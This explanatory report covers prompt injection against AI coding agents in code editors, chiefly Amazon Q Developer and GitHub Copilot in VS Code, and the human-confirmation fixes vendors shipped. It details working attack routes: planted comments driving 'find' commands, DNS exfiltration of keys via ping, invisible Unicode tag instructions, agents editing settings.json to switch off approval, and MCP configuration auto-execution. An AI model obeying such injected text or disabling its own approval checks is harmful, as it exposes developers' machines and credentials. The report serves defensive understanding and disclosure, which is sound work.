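# Prompt injection in AI coding agents inside code editors, and human confirmation before commands run

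## How injected text becomes a command

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services in a developer's project. Many developers use these agents inside a code editor. GitHub Copilot works in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Cursor and Amazon's Kiro are editors built around an agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run in a terminal or an editor panel. These agents read a lot of text that the developer did not write. Some of it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A coding agent can follow those instructions by running commands on the developer's computer.

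Since 2025, vendors have mostly patched such flaws with human confirmation, which requires a person to approve an action before the program runs it. Vendors also call this human-in-the-loop, or HITL. Cursor says its primary protection is a set of limits on the agent, including manual approval of sensitive actions. In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security researcher describes confirmation as having the same role in VS Code. How much protection confirmation gives depends on how an instruction gets from a file to the approval prompt, and on what else could block it.

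### The agent loop

A language model cannot touch a computer. Models "can only produce text", writes Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, and everything else is the work of a surrounding program called the harness. The two take turns:

1. The developer types a request. The harness builds a prompt around it, adding standing instructions, the structure of the project, the conversation so far and a definition of every tool the model may use.
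2. The harness sends all of this to the model. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. To run a project's tests, for example, the model names the terminal tool and supplies the command "npm test".
3. The harness checks the inputs, runs the tool and captures the output. For a terminal command, this is the moment at which a process starts on the machine.
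4. The harness adds the output to the conversation, builds a new prompt and calls the model again.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop can end, and the developer gets the text as the answer.

According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers one request, and each new prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt followed by the latest output. So a sentence that enters the conversation in the second round is still in the prompt in the twentieth, unless the harness has compressed the history into a summary. The developer wrote the first few lines of that conversation and may never read most of the rest.

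### One stream of text

In the traffic that the researcher at GitHub captured between VS Code and the Copilot servers, the harness labeled each message with a role: system for the vendor's instructions, user for the developer's request, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for tool output. However, the server merges all of these messages into a single text prompt.

OpenAI's published format for its open-weight gpt-oss models puts the whole prompt into one continuous string. Each message starts with a special marker and the name of the role, followed by the content and a closing marker. In the example in OpenAI's guide to the format, the string contains the instructions, the tool definitions, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned weather data, and the model continues the string from there. According to OpenAI, the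 model ranks the roles when instructions conflict, with system text at the top and tool output at the bottom.

The labels therefore reach the model, but nothing forces the model to obey them. In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the form's contents as code. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from everything before it, instructions and data alike. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark the data as data, but the underlying technology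 does not distinguish between the two. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how models treat role labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. The researchers then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. When text in the style of a user's message was labelled as tool output, the classifier for one model gave an 87.6% probability that it was user text and 9.3% that it was tool output,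 which indicates that the model's internal representation of the speaker followed the style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models often refuse injected instructions. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may refuse because it recognises that the text came from a tool and has no authority, or because it recognises the request as a familiar kind of attack. Only the first kind of recognition would carry over to an attack unlike any in the model's training, and they think current defences rely mainly on the second.

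### Where the text gets in

Direct prompt injection comes through the agent's own input box. In an editor the person at that box is usually the intended victim, so the cases that matter most are indirect: the instruction arrives in material the model reads while it works. An attacker may need no access to the developer's machine, or even to the project's code. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, catalogue the ways in, among them:

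- comments in source code, which have no effect when the program runs but which the model reads along with everything else
- rule files, in which a project keeps standing instructions for agents, so that the harness presents their contents as guidance to follow
- README files, other documentation and the manifest files that list a project's dependencies
- issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes), which on a public project almost anyone can write
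- web pages that the agent finds through a search or opens for reference
- the results, and even the descriptions, of tools that come from MCP servers

An MCP server is a helper program that gives an agent extra tools, such as control of a web browser or access to GitHub issues. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models with outside services, which Anthropic popularised from November 2024. A server can run on a remote machine or on the developer's own. When it runs on the developer's machine, the harness often starts it with a command from a configuration file. The example in VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* is a few lines long and consists mainly of a server's name, a command and its arguments.

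That makes MCP a risk in two ways. A server's results can carry injected text into the conversation, as a web page can. Writing to the configuration file amounts to choosing a command, so an agent that can edit the file may be able to run programs without using its terminal tool. In addition, the US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to new data without a fresh request for consent.

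### From a comment to a proposed command

In a hypothetical case, a developer downloads an open-source date library, opens it in an editor and asks the agent to fix a failing test. A stranger has used a comment in one of the library's files to instruct AI tools to run a command that saves a one-line greeting on the desktop. This command is harmless, but a real attacker's command would reach the agent the same way.

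Before the agent can do anything, the developer has to grant the project workspace trust, which allows its contents to run code. VS Code used to ask for trust in a dialog when a folder opened. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* describes the current default, in which a new folder opens in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and agents stay off until the developer grants trust. This is a good time to inspect an unfamiliar project, but anyone who wants the agent's help must grant trust before the agent has read any of it. After that, VS Code can start MCP servers from the project's own configuration without asking again.

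After the developer grants trust, the model returns a tool call in the first round to search for the test and read the files around it. The harness runs this call without asking for confirmation, because reading looks safe and confirming every file would be tedious. An input detector, which scans incoming material for injected text, could catch the comment at this point, before it is added to the conversation. Some detectors match known phrases, and others are language models. David C is wary of phrase lists because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

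If the comment gets through, the next prompt contains the developer's request, the source file and the stranger's instruction. The outcome then depends on whether the model itself resists the instruction. It may treat the comment as part of the file and carry on with the test, or it may return a tool call containing the greeting command. Nothing has happened to the machine yet, because the command is still only text.

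The harness now compares the command with an allowlist, a list of commands that may run without confirmation. VS Code's built-in rules allow common read-only commands and hold back risky ones, such as commands that delete files. If a line contains several commands, each must match a rule that allows it. A command that writes to the desktop should match no such rule, so the harness asks for human confirmation. The developer, who asked for a repaired test, sees a command that creates a file somewhere else and can decline it. VS Code's advice is to check the actual inputs of the tool call as well as the agent's explanation, which is sensible because the same model wrote both.

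Some products can use a separate call to a reviewer model, instead of a person, to approve or block an action. At one VS Code permission level, which Microsoft describes in *Manage approvals and permissions*, a model assesses every tool call and the developer sees only the calls the model does not approve.

If the command does run, a sandbox may still contain it. A sandbox limits access to files and the network, and the operating system enforces those limits regardless of what the model, the reviewer or the developer decided. If the desktop is outside the permitted folders, the attempt to write the greeting there fails.

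| Defence point | When it acts | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input detector | Before the text joins the conversation | Fixed code or a model, depending on the product |
| The model's own resistance | While the model writes its reply | A model's judgement |
| Allowlist | Before the command runs | Fixed code |
| Human confirmation | Before the command runs | Fixed code stops the action, a person decides |
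| Reviewer model | Before the command runs, in place of a person | A model's judgement |
| Sandbox | While the command runs | Fixed code in the operating system |

Trained resistance, detectors and reviewer models are all forms of model-side filtering, which can fail because a model can misjudge a situation. For that reason, David C wants designers to put most of their effort into fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do. Injected text can't persuade an allowlist, but an allowlist can still misclassify a command, because command languages are intricate and a command's effects are hard to predict from its text. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

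A person can decline a command only if the program shows it to them, and allowlists, settings and modes determine whether it does. In Copilot sessions, for example, VS Code can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the developer's own rules, even when one of those rules would have required a prompt. A mistake anywhere in the code that handles these checks can let a command run without confirmation, even though nobody chose to skip it.

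### What a command can reach

A command that an agent starts on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's own account. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* lists what GitLab's agents can access when they run locally. Their built-in file tools stay within the project's repository and skip files that the project tells Git to ignore. Their shell commands have neither limit and can open any file the developer can. The agents can also make network requests, start other programs and read all but three of the session's environment variables. These are named values that programs can read when they run, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. An attacker who steals a key can use it to get into systems beyond the developer's machine.

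A sandbox reduces this reach, though usually by less than its name suggests. In VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends one partly because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine prompts. Turning on the VS Code sandbox does not by itself block outgoing network connections, and the sandbox does not cover the editor's built-in file tools. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits. NVIDIA's security testers are stricter and consider it mandatory to block access to arbitrary sites and writes outside the project folder to defend against indirect injection.

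### CVE numbers and vendor bulletins

The public record of a flaw in one of these products is usually a CVE number and a notice from the vendor. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue that gives each flaw a single identifier made up of a year and a serial number. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and large vendors often assign them for their own products. For example, the NSA cites CVE-2025-49596, which let attackers run code remotely through a program for testing MCP servers until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A CVE number means that a flaw existed, but does not by itself mean that anyone used it in an attack.

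The vendor's bulletin typically names the affected versions, the consequences and the version that fixes the flaw. Researchers may also publish their own advisory. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code mcp.json Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how VS Code handled an MCP configuration file. In a few sentences, it records that the victim had to open a malicious project, that the attacker's code would then run "in the context of the current user", and that Microsoft had issued an update.

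## Amazon Q Developer: commands classed as read-only

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs as a plugin in VS Code, Visual Studio, Eclipse and the JetBrains editors. According to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide*, its agent arrived in editors on 1 May 2025 and gained support there for MCP servers on 12 June. In *Intelligent coding at your fingertips*, the AWS blog post that introduced the agent, the author asks it to create a new project. The agent proposes a shell command and displays two buttons, Run and Reject. The author presents this step as a way to "retain control over the development process".

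Amazon Q Developer ran some commands without human confirmation. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that it could run "ping", a common network test, without asking. He looked for the reason in the plugin's code and found that a comment in a source file could start any program on the developer's machine.

### Three classes of command

Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how Rehberger searched the code for the word "ping" and found definitions that sorted shell commands into three classes: read-only, mutate and destructive. The tool that runs shell commands normally needed the developer's consent, but commands classed as read-only ran without human confirmation. The class was in effect an allowlist that AWS had written and shipped inside the plugin, and a developer could use Amazon Q every day without knowing the list existed.

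A read-only class is useful because asking users to confirm every command that inspects a project would soon cause approval fatigue. However, the plugin classified commands by name, which is a poor guide to what a command can do.

"find" is the clearest example. It normally only reads, listing the files that match a description, such as every file changed in the past week. But one option deletes those files, and another runs a program on each of them, which lets find start anything the developer's account can start. Once find was classed as read-only, keeping the other two classes separate achieved very little, because a command from either could run inside a find command.

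Rehberger showed this with a small program whose source file contained planted instructions in a comment. When he asked Amazon Q to explain the file, the agent followed the instructions and ran a find command that opened the calculator, without asking him to confirm. Opening the calculator is a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could run other programs. He then got the agent to download and run a program that put his machine under remote control, which took extra work because the model refused some of the steps.

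This mistake is easy to make. Vercel, a web hosting company, teaches a similar name-based check in a course on building agents, and warns students that it catches the usual delete command but misses deletions made with `find`. Vercel keeps the check because it is easy to understand, and adds that production systems look for dangerous patterns in the whole command. *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, documents a stricter design. When an agent sends a command to a machine through this tool, no real shell starts. Datadog has rewritten each available command with its own safety limits. This takes far more work than a table of names, but the limits apply to what the command does.

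### How a name lookup carries data out

"ping" checks whether another computer answers, and "dig" looks up the records for a domain name. Both can send information off the developer's machine. The read-only label was correct only in the narrow sense that neither command changes anything on that machine.

They do it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. When a program needs the address for a name, the computer sends a query, which reaches the server responsible for that domain unless another server on the way already has the answer. Anyone who registers a domain can run that server and record every name it receives. An attacker can therefore steal a password by getting the agent to look up a name under their own domain with the password as its first part. The query carries the password to the attacker's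 server even if the name doesn't exist or the ping gets no reply.

Rehberger asked ChatGPT which of the commands in the read-only class could leak data, and it named ping and dig. A companion post from Embrace The Red, also titled *Amazon Q Developer*, describes the test that followed. The planted comment was again in a source file, and the developer only asked Amazon Q to explain that file. Amazon Q read the first line of the project's .env file, where developers often keep access keys, and ran ping on a hostname that contained that line. A recording of the network traffic showed the key leaving the machine.

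Amazon Q ran both steps without asking for confirmation, because it trusted its file-reading tool by default and classed ping as read-only. Each permission looks harmless by itself. Classifying commands only by whether they change something will miss this kind of attack, since stealing a key doesn't change any files.

AWS later also named the commands "grep", which searches for text inside files, and "echo", which prints text. It did not explain what an attacker could do with them. One well-known risk with echo is that a shell can redirect the printed text into a file, so a line that starts with echo can overwrite that file.

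### Instructions the developer cannot see

In both demonstrations, a developer who read the source file first could have noticed the comment. Rehberger's third report, Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, describes an attack that a developer could not have noticed by reading the file.

It relied on invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F holds "tag" characters, originally meant to mark the language of a text invisibly. An editor doesn't display them, but a language model receives them with the rest of the file, and some models can read them as ordinary letters. A careful developer could therefore check the file line by line and find only a harmless program, while the model reads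 text that the editor doesn't show.

Amazon Q used Anthropic's Claude models, which Rehberger says are known to follow instructions written in hidden characters. OpenAI was the only vendor he knew of that had addressed the problem in its model or the surrounding service. Companies building products on Claude therefore had to remove the characters themselves, and Amazon Q did not. Hidden instructions were less reliable than plain text because newer Claude models sometimes refused them, but Rehberger got them to work together with the find flaw, so the developer could see neither the instruction nor a request to approve the command.

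To run something, the model has to issue a command that the shell understands. A confirmation prompt can show the developer that command, but not what led the model to issue it. A developer who sees an odd `find` command and goes back to the file for an explanation will still see nothing there, and may well assume the command is justified.

### The July fixes

AWS made the repairs in a language server, a background program that gives an editor language-specific features, such as completing a half-typed name or underlining an error. The editor and the server exchange messages in a standard format, so several editors can share one server. Language Servers for AWS supply Amazon Q's AI features in all four families of editors this way, so one repair can reach every plugin. The plugin and the server inside it have separate version numbers. Rehberger dates the `find` repair to plugin version 1.85,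 while AWS gives a language server version for the same day.

| Problem | Rehberger's report | Repair, according to AWS |
|---|---|---|
| find, grep and echo run without confirmation | 4 July 2025 (find) | 17 July, Language Server 1.22.0 |
| ping and dig run without confirmation | 5 July | 29 July, Language Server 1.24.0 |
| Invisible characters hide instructions | 5 July | Resolved as of 8 August, AWS told Rehberger; the later bulletin points to version 1.22.0 |

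AWS gave public notice on 7 October 2025 in bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which also covers a flaw in Kiro. The remedy for Amazon Q is in every case a new version that requires human confirmation for the commands in question. Embrace The Red concluded from the code changes that AWS had simply moved `find` from the read-only class to the mutate class.

Rehberger had suggested that AWS require confirmation either for every find command or only for those with an option that runs programs or deletes files. AWS apparently chose to require it for every find command. This is safer because nobody has to keep a list of dangerous options complete, but developers now also have to confirm harmless searches, which adds to approval fatigue.

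AWS announced no change to the model. A comment that could make Amazon Q propose a find command on 16 July could still do so on 18 July, but the developer could now choose Run or Reject before the command ran. Rehberger had recommended that the plugin strip out invisible characters before the model reads the text, but the AWS bulletin mentions only the confirmation step.

The fix also kept the read-only class. AWS removed the commands that researchers had reported, but any other command with an overlooked ability would have stayed in the class until somebody noticed it. The command-line version of Amazon Q is more cautious. According to AWS's *Built-in Tools*, it approves read-only commands automatically only if the user turns that setting on. Users can also list commands to allow or deny, and the program checks the denied commands first.

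### Whether the flaws deserved a CVE

AWS fixed the find flaw within two weeks of the report, and Rehberger thanked the Amazon Q team for it. He and AWS disagreed about what to tell customers. By his account, AWS asked him to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE number and coordinate the announcement. The day before he published, AWS told him that the attack "first requires system compromise" and would not get a CVE number. At that point, AWS did not plan to issue a public advisory either.

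AWS issued an advisory in October, crediting Embrace The Red, HiddenLayer and MaccariTA. But it assigned no CVE to the Amazon Q flaws, and it stressed the conditions an attack requires. According to AWS, attacks using find, grep or echo require an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file", while attacks using ping or dig require a developer to accept a suggestion that came from the injected text.

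These conditions reduce the risk. An attacker can't start a program in an idle editor. A developer has to obtain the attacker's file and direct the agent to it, and the model then has to follow the instruction, which it does not always do. A flaw in a server that anyone on the internet can attack at any time is plainly worse. Customers also have less to do than with most software, because the language server normally updates itself.

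Rehberger replies that the conditions describe ordinary work. In his demonstration, the developer opened a project that contained a malicious file and asked what the file did. The access was intentional only in the sense that the developer chose the file. Nothing about the file showed that it was malicious, and if it used tag characters, even a close reading would not have revealed this. He found it unclear what AWS meant by a prior compromise of the system. The phrase is hard to reconcile with the demonstration, in which the attacker had no access to the machine until the find command ran.

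Rehberger also pointed to how other vendors had treated similar flaws. Microsoft had fixed one in GitHub Copilot under CVE-2025-53773, and he considered the impact the same because both flaws let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine without consent. The DNS flaw resembled one in Claude Code that had become CVE-2025-55284. He had rated the Amazon version as high severity, and he objected that a million users would not learn why they should update. His first attempt to report it had also been awkward, since Amazon's AI products were outside the scope of its disclosure programme and Amazon took several days to add them.

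AWS's own practice makes its position harder to defend. In July 2025 it assigned CVE-2025-8217 to a separate incident, in which an intruder got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error stopped the code from running. In August 2026 AWS assigned a CVE to a flaw in one of its MCP servers that could expose login credentials, and the title of AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) includes the words "via Prompt Injection". AWS can therefore assign a CVE to a flaw even when exploiting it requires injected text.

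Rehberger's argument is stronger. A CVE number only identifies a flaw. The severity score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit, with separate entries for attack conditions and for what the victim must do. The error was also of a familiar kind. A permission table had a wrong entry, AWS corrected it, and the versions before and after the correction behave differently. The wrong entry was present on every run, although the model's unpredictability affects how often an attack succeeds.

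### Commands in a project's configuration

The next serious flaw in Amazon Q could be exploited even if the model made no mistake. On 23 June 2026 AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin on two errors in the same language server. The security company Wiz had found the first on 17 April and reported it three days later.

The flaw was in how Amazon Q started MCP servers. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* explains that the plugin looked for a configuration file in the open project and launched the servers it listed. Anyone who could put that file in the project could therefore run a command of their choice on the developer's machine. In Wiz's test, the command ran after the victim copied a project, opened the folder in VS Code and activated Amazon Q. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reported that copying the project was enough, which goes further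 than Wiz's account.

The new process also inherited the developer's environment variables, which for people who work with cloud services often include live credentials for their company's account. Wiz demonstrated this by running a command that shows which AWS account is logged in and sending the output to another server. Wiz says the ways a malicious project might reach someone include a package whose name is one typo away from a popular one and a coding test in a fake job interview, a known North Korean tactic.

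Amazon Q had permission settings for MCP tools, but they applied only after the server offering the tools had started. By then, a command that an attacker had hidden in the server's entry would already have run. AWS's *MCP configuration for Q Developer in the IDE* describes three choices for each tool, which are to ask every time, always allow, or deny. It also says that a project's settings took precedence over the user's general ones, including those for permissions. This is convenient for a team that shares a project, but it is a poor default when the project comes from a stranger.

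### Whether trusting the folder was consent

AWS and Wiz disagree about how much the developer had consented to. AWS says in its bulletin that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted", while Wiz says that Amazon Q loaded the configuration with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". The Hacker News treats this mostly as a difference of framing, since a developer could have trusted the folder without ever approving the server. But if the plugin made no trust check at all, as Wiz says, AWS's condition would be wrong, and a developer who had declined to trust the folder might also have been exposed.

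AWS has a reasonable case if it is right about the facts. VS Code defines workspace trust as a decision about whether the editor and its extensions may run a project's code "without your explicit approval". By that definition, a person who trusts a folder has agreed to let its code run without further approval. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* presents the feature as a way to spare extension makers from building such a safeguard themselves, because the editor asks the user once for all of them.

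The case is weaker as a description of what people understand when they grant trust. The trust question covers a whole folder and does not show the command that is about to run. Developers also have a strong reason to agree early, because VS Code keeps its agents off until they do. Their agreement is formally permission, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have approved this command.

The severity score suggests that AWS did not regard the trust step as much of a barrier either. *CVE-2026-12957 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists AWS's score of 8.5 out of 10, which counts as high. AWS rated the victim's part in the attack as "passive", which in the scoring system means limited, involuntary interaction. The rating would be "active" if the user had to make a specific and conscious choice that enabled the attack. AWS also entered no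 damage to systems beyond the developer's machine. Wiz's demonstration, in which a stolen login could lead to a company's cloud account, suggests that this understates the possible damage.

AWS released the fix on 12 May 2026 in Language Server 1.65.0, about three weeks after Wiz's report and six weeks before the public notice. Amazon Q now displays a warning when a project lists an untrusted MCP server, and the developer can inspect the command and reject it. As in 2025, this relies on human confirmation, but the question is much better than the one about the folder because it appears when the server is about to start and concerns one particular command. According to The Next Web, AWS also restricted the environment variables that MCP servers can access. This limits what a malicious server can steal, even if the developer approves it by mistake.

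The second flaw in the bulletin, CVE-2026-12958, involved symbolic links, which are small files that redirect a program to a file in another location. Amazon Q did not check where these links led, so a link in a malicious project could point outside the project's folder. Arawa's *Arbitrary file write in Language Servers for AWS* (2026) records that this made it possible to write files there, and lists the same score of 8.5. A developer who trusted one folder could therefore have files changed that they had never offered to the agent. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.69.0 and advises customers to install at least that version. It told SecurityWeek that the language server updates automatically unless a customer's network prevents it, and that reloading the editor triggers the update.

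The Hacker News reports no known use of CVE-2026-12957 in a real attack. Wiz places it in a series of flaws that includes ones in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf and goes back to a 2020 flaw in VS Code, long before coding agents. Editors have had to treat project files as input that may come from an attacker for years, and agents added a new and very direct way for those files to start programs.

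AWS is ending support for the Amazon Q Developer editor plugins. According to its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, AWS stopped accepting new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will support the plugins, including critical fixes, until 30 April 2027. It is directing users to Kiro, which has shortened the default list of actions its agent may take without asking. As of version 1.0, the agent may read files in the workspace and run read-only Git commands, and must ask before doing anything else.

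## GitHub Copilot in VS Code: an agent able to edit its own approval settings

Amazon Q ran dangerous commands without asking because AWS had misclassified them. GitHub Copilot had a different weakness in the summer of 2025. VS Code correctly asked for human confirmation before Copilot ran a risky command, but a single line in a text file could turn that check off, and Copilot could edit text files without asking.

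Rehberger, who found the Amazon Q flaws, reported this flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft published it on 12 August as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. A security researcher at GitHub found several related flaws in Copilot around the same time. Most of the fixes ask the developer for one more confirmation.

### From a file edit to a command

VS Code keeps a project's settings in a settings.json file inside the project folder, so everyone who opens the project gets the same settings. One setting approved every tool call automatically. Microsoft called it experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

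In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes noticing that Copilot could create and change project files without approval, writing each change straight to disk. He then looked for a project file that would make this more serious, and soon found the approval setting. In his demonstration, Copilot followed instructions planted in a source file and added the line that turns off confirmation to the project's settings. VS Code applied it at once, so Copilot then ran a command that opened the calculator without any confirmation appearing.

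Rehberger also used the flaw to put a machine under remote control. He pointed out that an attacker with this control could plant the same instructions in the developer's other projects, and colleagues who downloaded those projects would then spread the instructions further. A version of the attack with invisible characters worked several times, though models often refused it, and VS Code typically warns about such characters.

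Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported the same flaw, and researcher Ari Marzuk seems to have found it independently. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem. If three people came across it within a few months, it can't have been very hard to find.

MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the entry in the CVE catalogue, lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, in versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. But Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate product. A company that checked its software against the entry would have found no reason to update VS Code. The entry also includes an assessment made the day after publication by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw and did not consider it easy to automate, but rated its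 technical impact as "total".

Rehberger says that Microsoft fixed the flaw with its August security updates, but it is unclear what those updates changed in VS Code itself. The change that most directly addresses his attack came a month later, in a release on 11 September. Microsoft announced in the release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), that the agent would ask for confirmation before editing certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, files outside the open project, and "dotfiles", whose names start with a dot and which often hold configuration.

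### Permissions that the agent can rewrite

A permission system fails if the party it restrains can edit it. In Copilot's case, the editor worked as its programmers intended when it saved settings.json, reloaded the settings and skipped the confirmation. Their design was reasonable as long as only people edited the file, because a new line then meant that somebody with access to the project wanted it there. Once an agent could add a line on a stranger's instructions, its presence no longer showed that the developer wanted it.

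When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he looked again and found that editing other project files could have similar effects to changing the approval setting. One of these files lists tasks, which are commands the editor can run for a project, and another lists MCP servers. Many developers also use several agents in the same project, and each agent may keep its own configuration there, so one agent could add commands to another's allowlist. A vendor that stops its agent from editing its own settings still depends on all the other vendors to stop theirs from doing so. Amazon's Kiro had the same fault.

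The editor can fix this in two obvious ways. It can ask a person before the agent changes a sensitive file, or it can store permissions where the agent's edits can't affect them.

Rehberger recommended that a person ideally approve every change to a file, and noted that many other editors show the proposed change before applying it. Microsoft chose to require approval only for changes to sensitive files, which developers can define further with their own patterns. This is much less tiring, since an agent may edit dozens of ordinary source files in an afternoon. However, it relies on a complete list of the files that can cause harm, and Amazon's experience with commands suggests that such lists have gaps.

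By late 2026 Microsoft had also adopted part of the second repair. When a developer saves an approval for a terminal command or a website in a Copilot session, VS Code stores it in the user's own settings, outside the project. According to VS Code's documentation on approvals, VS Code sends changes in those user settings to the program that runs the agent on the developer's machine, but does not copy a project's settings to it. A line planted in a project file should therefore no longer be able to approve a terminal command for that agent.

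An agent with terminal access can change the user's settings file by running a command as well as by editing it directly. According to VS Code's security guide, confirmation for sensitive files covers supported edits but does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools. VS Code also tries to detect terminal commands that write outside the project and prompts the user to approve them, but Microsoft describes this detection as limited.

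### Three ways past confirmation

The researcher at GitHub found three ways to make Copilot do something harmful without user confirmation. In each test, the planted instructions were in a GitHub issue, and the researcher simply asked Copilot about that issue.

The first flaw was in the tool that fetches web pages, which asked for confirmation unless the address belonged to a trusted site. By default, the trusted sites were the developer's own machine and several Microsoft and GitHub domains. VS Code compared the address with a text pattern without first separating out the site's name, so an address on an untrusted site could pass if a trusted name appeared later in it. Copilot read the developer's GitHub token, a key that programs use to access a GitHub account, from a local file and sent it to an outside site as part of a web address.

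The second flaw was in the editor's small built-in browser, which is meant for previewing websites that a developer is still building. It also loaded outside pages, and Copilot could open them without asking the user. Opening a page whose address contains the token leaks the token, just as fetching the page would.

The third flaw concerned file edits. After Copilot changed a file, VS Code showed the developer two buttons, "keep" and "undo". Copilot had already saved the change, so pressing "keep" did nothing. As GitHub explains, any program that watches the file could act on the change before the developer had decided. The researcher had Copilot edit the user's settings so that the entry for an MCP server would start the calculator instead. VS Code reloaded the settings, and the calculator opened before the researcher could respond. This attack was more noticeable than the other two because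 the edit was visible on the screen, but a developer who noticed it would have been too late to stop it.

Microsoft also addressed the MCP part of this attack directly. According to Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), VS Code began showing a dialog when a new or changed MCP server started for the first time. This dialog was especially necessary because the same release let VS Code start changed servers automatically.

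| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| Faulty check of trusted web addresses | VS Code separated fetching from the trusted list and asks before it contacts a new address |
| Browser tool opened outside pages unasked | VS Code asks before it opens a new address |
| Edits outside the project took effect before review | VS Code stopped the agent from making them; version 1.104 asks for confirmation |
| Edits to sensitive project files took effect before review | Version 1.104 asks before the edit |
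| A changed MCP entry could start a program at once | Version 1.103 asks the user to trust the server |

Every fix in the table adds a confirmation, and in three of the five rows that is the only change. Copilot still saves ordinary edits before anyone reviews them. GitHub says this is intentional, because the agent makes changes step by step across several files.

Microsoft has since loosened some of these protections. In sessions that use VS Code's older harness, the agent can again contact sites on the list of trusted domains without confirmation. MCP servers in the project's own configuration no longer need separate approval once the developer has trusted the folder. In autumn 2025, the developer would have had to approve both the edit that planted an MCP entry in a project and the new server, but now only the edit needs approval.

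### Why vendors reach for confirmation

GitHub calls confirmation for sensitive tools the "primary defense" against both injected text and a model's own errors. The choice makes sense for a product like Copilot, because the way models handle untrusted text is, in GitHub's words, "something VS Code can't control". VS Code works with models from several companies, including models that run on the developer's own computer, and each company trains its models differently.

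The developer may not know which model is running. Version 1.104 introduced an automatic mode that chose among four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October 2026, a feature called Copilot Fusion could use several models on one request.

Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, reports a test by the security company Adversa AI, which planted instructions in a web page and had Copilot's command-line version read the page with confirmation turned off. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. When the model is selected automatically, the user neither chooses it nor sees which one is running. A confirmation step would have paused the action in every case until the user made a decision.

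The confirmation step can stop an injected command because it is fixed code in the editor, which does not follow instructions in injected text. But in CVE-2025-53773, that code relied on a setting that injected text could get the agent to change.

Confirmation also responds to what the agent tries to do, such as contacting a new address or editing a settings file, so unlike an input detector, it does not depend on the attacker's wording. In the test with the GitHub token, a developer who had asked for a summary of an issue would have seen a request to open an unfamiliar site, and could have found that odd without knowing anything about prompt injection.

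A vendor can also add a confirmation quickly. AWS added one for the find command 13 days after Rehberger's report. VS Code released new versions about once a month in 2025, and versions 1.144 and 1.145 came out a week apart in the autumn of 2026. Making a model more resistant to prompt injection takes longer, and for many of the models in Copilot, another company has to do it.

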